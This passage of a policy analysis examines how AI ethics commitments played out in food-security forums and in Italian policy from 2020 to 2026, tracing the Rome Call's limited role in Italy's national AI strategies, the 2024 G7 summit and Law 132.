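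Governments have taken up the same questions in the Committee on World Food Security, a UN forum in Rome that also includes civil society and business. Its expert panel, the HLPE-FSN, prepared a background paper, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), for a meeting on 30 June 2026. The panel found the best evidence for narrow tools with a precisely defined task, mainly in raising production and giving early warning. It found little evidence on nutrition, and a documented gap between what vendors claim and what users see. It also described how AI can be least reliable where mistakes would do the most harm. Models learn from places with plenty of data, but places with little data, such as parts of the Sahel and the Horn of Africa, are often where hunger threatens. The panel advised defining the problem first and choosing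 the simplest solution that fits, even if it isn't digital.

The debate continued at the Committee's plenary in October 2026, where Elisabetta Gotor, a scientist at an agricultural research alliance, presented reflections from the June meeting. In Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Who decides what AI does to our food?*, Gotor and a colleague write that the argument has moved from whether AI is good or bad to "Under what conditions, for whom, and governed by whom?" They judge the benefits "real, but narrower than the promise". Early-warning models do reasonably well with climate shocks, which is encouraging for tools like FAO's drought index, but they largely miss hunger caused by conflict. Gotor and her colleague also want tools judged by their effect on food security and nutrition, not by the number of users.

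FAO's senior staff now concede much of this. Its chief scientist, Charles Spillane, said in Geneva in July 2026 that "AI access is not the same as AI impact", and that innovation which reaches only the largest and best-resourced farms will not bring the changes that food systems need. He warned that careless use of AI would probably deepen existing inequalities, and FAO quotes him describing the Global Initiative as part of the answer. The initiative's focus is technical, so it may make farm data easier to share before anyone has settled who owns it. Martin names wrong advice on pesticides, loss of control over data and dependence on technology among the risks. He also said in FAO's *AI for Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that AI is worth using only when it "demonstrably improves outcomes for farmers, communities or institutions".

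FAO's best-known statistic on AI advice doesn't yet meet that test. In his 2025 Geneva speech, Qu said that generative AI had cut the cost of advising a farmer from $30 to $3, and could cut it to 30 cents. FAO offers such advice with the organisation Digital Green, and Martin describes a joint project in Ethiopia and a similar FAO project in Mozambique. If the $3 figure is right, $3 million could reach a million farmers instead of 100,000, which would matter a great deal to a poor country's advisory service. But in Spillane's terms, the figure measures access. Qu did not say whether the farmers followed the advice or harvested more, or whether those with the smallest plots gained as much as neighbours with more land. A mistake in the advice, such as a wrong pesticide dose, could also reach ten times as many fields for the same money.

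## How Italian governments used the Call, 2020–2026

Paola Pisano, who signed the Rome Call for Italy, had little control over the laws and school curricula it asked for. She was a minister without portfolio who coordinated digital policy from the prime minister's office, while other ministries controlled schools, industry and the courts.

### Pisano's year with the Call

The Call was Pisano's second agreement on AI ethics in February 2020. On 17 February, eleven days before the ceremony, she signed a memorandum with the Leonardo Foundation, which the Italian defence and aerospace company Leonardo had set up. According to FIRSTonline's *Artificial intelligence, agreement between the Government and the Leonardo Foundation*, the aim was to propose a "code of compliance" for AI in the public and private sectors, as a step towards certifying systems as ethically and legally sustainable. On paper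 this was more ambitious than the Call, which has no assessment that a signatory could fail.

Pisano's comments on the memorandum also suggest why she signed the Call. She wanted officials to use AI for repetitive procedures that involve little discretion, provided the systems were ethical and centred on people. She presented this as a way to meet the constitution's requirement for efficient administration, and she described much the same aim to reporters at the Vatican event. Ethical commitments probably appealed to her because they made it easier to defend bringing AI into public offices.

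The University of Parma's 2020 project note *Elementi di Intelligenza Artificiale* lists both agreements among the minister's AI initiatives. It describes the Call as a declaration of intent involving the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM, and omits FAO. FAO also omitted Italy when it listed its co-signatories that September. FAO and the Italian government seem to have had little to do with each other under the Call.

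The note is mainly about Elements of AI, an online course that Pisano's office agreed to promote with Roma Tre University and the Cotec foundation. The course is free and takes about 25 hours, and anyone who correctly completes 90% of the exercises receives a certificate. It suits the Call's request for lifelong education but did not come from the Call. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor created it, and Finland offered to have it translated into every official EU language during its presidency of the EU Council in 2019.

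Pisano's ministry cited the Call again on 4 December 2020, at the first meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts that France and Canada had launched that June. The Italian Ministry for Technological Innovation's *Minister Pisano participated in the first international meeting of GPAI* (2020) presents the signature of the Call, alongside the national AI strategy, as evidence of Italy's ethical approach. In her quoted remarks, Pisano discussed sharing health data between countries and making the public sector more efficient, but did not mention the Call.

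Pisano, who had signed the Call for Italy as minister, left office in February 2021, when Mario Draghi replaced Giuseppe Conte as prime minister. Vittorio Colao, a former head of Vodafone, took over the post, retitled Minister for Technological Innovation and Digital Transition. Giorgia Meloni, who became prime minister in October 2022, appointed no such minister and gave the work to Alessio Butti, an undersecretary without a seat in the cabinet.

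### Three strategies that do not mention it

Italian governments published three AI strategies after the signing. None of them contains the words "Rome Call" or "algorethics".

The Italian Government's *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020) appeared in September 2020, seven months after the signing ceremony. It names four foundations for Italian policy: the EU's plans, international forums, cooperation between the state and business, and AI that is human-centred, reliable and sustainable. The forums include the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI.

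The omission could have innocent explanations. The Ministry of Economic Development, not Pisano's office, led the work, which drew on proposals from a group of 30 experts. According to a consultation paper from the Italian Government, the experts wrote those proposals between January and June 2019, before the Call existed. But the strategy also includes later material, such as a mention of the Global Partnership, which is younger than the Call. The Ministry of Economic Development also knew about the work on ethics by Pisano's ministry, but chose to cite a different part of it, a planned "alliance for sustainable AI" that would set guiding principles and minimum rules for AI products.

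Some of their proposals were also more concrete than the Call's principle of responsibility. They wanted compulsory insurance against harm from AI, modelled on car insurance, and a national fund to pay for uninsured harm. They also wanted one or more bodies to check that AI systems complied with the rules and to act against abuses.

The name "RenAIssance" may have come to the Vatican from Italian policy. The experts' fifth draft, MISE's *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), is subtitled "Towards the RenAIssance" and dates from 10 May 2019, nine months before the Vatican congress of the same name. Paolo Benanti, the friar who helped present the Call to the press, belonged to both the expert group and the Academy, so he may have brought the name with him. The pun is also obvious enough for two groups to have thought of it separately.

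Within two years of Pisano's two agreements, the Italian Government had turned to the EU for both its ethical principles and its plans for certification. Its *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021) sets out 24 policies under the principle that "Italian AI is a European AI". The programme commits Italy to the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group had published in 2019, and ties the certification of high-risk products to the EU's draft AI regulation. It does not mention the Leonardo Foundation's code. Rivalry between ministries can't explain this omission, because Colao's office co-wrote the programme.

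The third strategy, the *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, comes from the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which oversees the digitisation of public services. Its introduction traces Italian policy through a 2018 analysis of AI's effects on society, the experts' 2020 proposals and the 2021 strategic programme, but leaves out the Call. A preference for binding law is unlikely to explain the omission, because the strategy cites the Bletchley declaration, a voluntary statement on AI risks that governments signed in Britain in November 2023.

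The Call would have fitted in at least two parts of the strategy. The strategy proposes an ethics committee to supervise each project that builds a large Italian AI model. It also promises guidelines for public bodies that buy AI, which is close to what Pisano said in 2020 that she wanted from the Call. The guidelines are meant to ensure that products are safe, meet officials' needs and comply with the law, but the strategy gives the Call no role in them.

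The strategy also warns, much as Archbishop Paglia did about Western food technology, that foreign AI models could spread foreign values and make cultures more alike. It proposes an industrial remedy, in which Italy would build more of its own systems. AgID takes a similarly industrial view of farming, listing agrifood with furniture and clothing among the "Made in Italy" industries that AI could make more competitive. The two earlier strategies also made farming a priority, mainly to raise competitiveness and reduce waste in Italy, and did not mention the farmers in poor countries whom FAO had in mind.

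### The G7 summit of 2024

Meloni gave the Call its most prominent mention by an Italian leader on 26 April 2024, while Italy held the G7 presidency. In the Italian Government's *G7* (2024), she announced that Pope Francis would join the leaders' session on AI in June, the first time a pope would take part in a G7 summit. She praised the work the Holy See had begun with the Rome Call, explained algorethics as "giving ethics to algorithms", and said Italy intended to make the most of this work and bring it to the other leaders' attention.

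Meloni presented the Call as the Vatican's achievement and did not mention that Italy had already committed to it by signing. The signature came from Conte's government, which her party had opposed, so she may not have wanted to draw attention to it. Her advisers may also have forgotten it, since the national strategies did not mention it. She promised only to bring the Call to other leaders' attention, which is much less than asking them to sign it.

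*President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (Meloni, 2024), given on 14 June, mentioned neither the Call nor algorethics. Meloni introduced the Pope and left the subject to him. The address was a short welcome to a session that also covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean, so the omission means little.

Francis told the leaders that he had welcomed the signing of the Call and its support for algorethics, which he described as a way of moderating algorithms ethically. His main argument was that a machine can choose between options by applying criteria or statistics, but a decision also takes wisdom and judgment, which only people can supply. He gave the example of software that helps a judge decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software uses categories such as the type of offence to predict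 whether the prisoner will reoffend, but a person can change in ways the categories don't reflect. He also asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The leaders' communiqué built instead on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began during its 2023 G7 presidency. That process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The leaders backed a system for companies to report on how they follow the code, and planned further work on AI in the workplace. They spoke of "human-centered" technology, as the G7 had done before the Pope's visit. They did not commit their countries to the Rome Call or to the weapons ban.

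Italy kept the promise as Meloni had worded it, because the other leaders heard about the Call from the Pope himself. The summit gave the Call more publicity than any earlier event had. But the Call didn't displace the G7's existing voluntary code, which companies and officials were already working on.

### Benanti's work for the government

If the Call influenced Italian policy without being named, it most likely did so through Benanti. He is a Franciscan who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian University in Rome, and he did much to popularise the word "algorethics". In late 2023 the government put him on the committee of 14 experts that prepared the 2024–2026 strategy. In January 2024 he replaced the former prime minister Giuliano Amato as chair of a commission in the prime minister's office on AI and the news media. The commission advises on matters such as disinformation,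 copyright and journalists' jobs, but cannot regulate.

These appointments show that the government valued Benanti's advice, but it is harder to show that they brought the Call into policy. He was one of 14 members of the strategy committee, and its strategy leaves out the Call, which he had helped to promote. The other members could have adopted some of his ideas without naming the Call, but the ideas that seem closest to it, such as human-centred and reliable AI, were already in Italian and European documents before February 2020.

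### Law 132 and the six principles

Italy's AI law is a better test, because it is binding and its general principles can be compared with the Call's. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 took effect that October. It covers AI in areas such as health care, work, the courts and public administration, and creates a criminal offence for harmful deepfakes. Its text does not mention the Rome Call. Most of its principles are in Article 3, and the table compares them with those in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines.

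| Rome Call, 2020 | Law 132, 2025 | EU expert group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Equality of the sexes; access for people with disabilities | Diversity and fairness |
| Responsibility | "Responsible" use, among the law's aims in Article 1 | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Non-discrimination | Non-discrimination |
| Reliability | Accuracy; reliable data and processes | Technical robustness |
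| Security and privacy | Security, data protection and confidentiality | Safety, privacy and data governance |
| Not among the six | Human autonomy and oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| Not among the six | Sustainability | Social and environmental well-being |

All six of the Call's principles have some counterpart in the law, but the last two rows suggest that parliament drew on the European guidelines instead. Human oversight and sustainability are in both the law and the guidelines but are not among the Call's six principles, although the Call discusses care for the planet elsewhere. Article 3 of the law also requires respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and explainability, which are three of the guidelines' four basic ethical principles. The fourth, fairness, is close to the law's rule against discrimination.

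Documents also link the guidelines to the law. The European experts published the guidelines in April 2019, ten months before the Call, and Italy endorsed them in its 2021 programme. The EU then cited their seven requirements in the preamble to the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI, and Law 132 requires courts and officials to interpret its provisions in line with that Act. The similarities between the Call and the law probably come from this shared European background. The Call may have made the same ideas more familiar to Italian politicians, but everything in the law can be explained without it.

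The summit also can't have been the origin of the bill, because Meloni's cabinet approved the draft on 23 April 2024, three days before she announced the Pope's visit. Parliament amended the bill over the following 17 months, so the Pope's speech could still have affected the debate.

Italy's AI law states that it creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act for the AI systems and general-purpose models which that Act covers. This matches the 2024–2026 strategy, in which the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) warned against adding national rules on top of European ones. The law names AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency as the authorities that apply and enforce the AI Act. A company that breaks the Act's rules in Italy can be investigated and fined whether or not it has signed the Call.

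### A lasting reference or a diplomatic theme

Meloni returned to the subject in May 2025, when she assured the newly elected Pope Leo XIV that Italy would continue working with the Holy See for AI that is ethical and serves people. The government that signed the Call was a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the centre-left, whereas Meloni leads a coalition of the right. The best argument for seeing the Call as a lasting ethical reference in Italy is that politicians who agree on little else have found the same language useful. Such a reference can matter without being cited, by making it normal for a prime minister to discuss AI in terms of human dignity as well as growth.

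Italian leaders used the Call's language at an international meeting, before a summit and in dealings with a pope, but officials turned to European texts when they wrote strategies and laws. This pattern suggests that the Call was mainly a diplomatic theme, useful in relations with the Vatican and other governments, rather than a guide to domestic policy. Italy has particular reasons to care about the Vatican, which is inside its capital and influences many of its voters.

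The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for policy. The first is harder to test because a change in how politicians talk leaves few traces, and EU membership would have pushed Italy towards similar rules anyway. Clearer evidence could come from decisions that European law leaves to Italy, such as what schools teach about AI or which ethical conditions a ministry sets when it buys an AI system. The current strategy runs to 2026, so its successor will have to address both.
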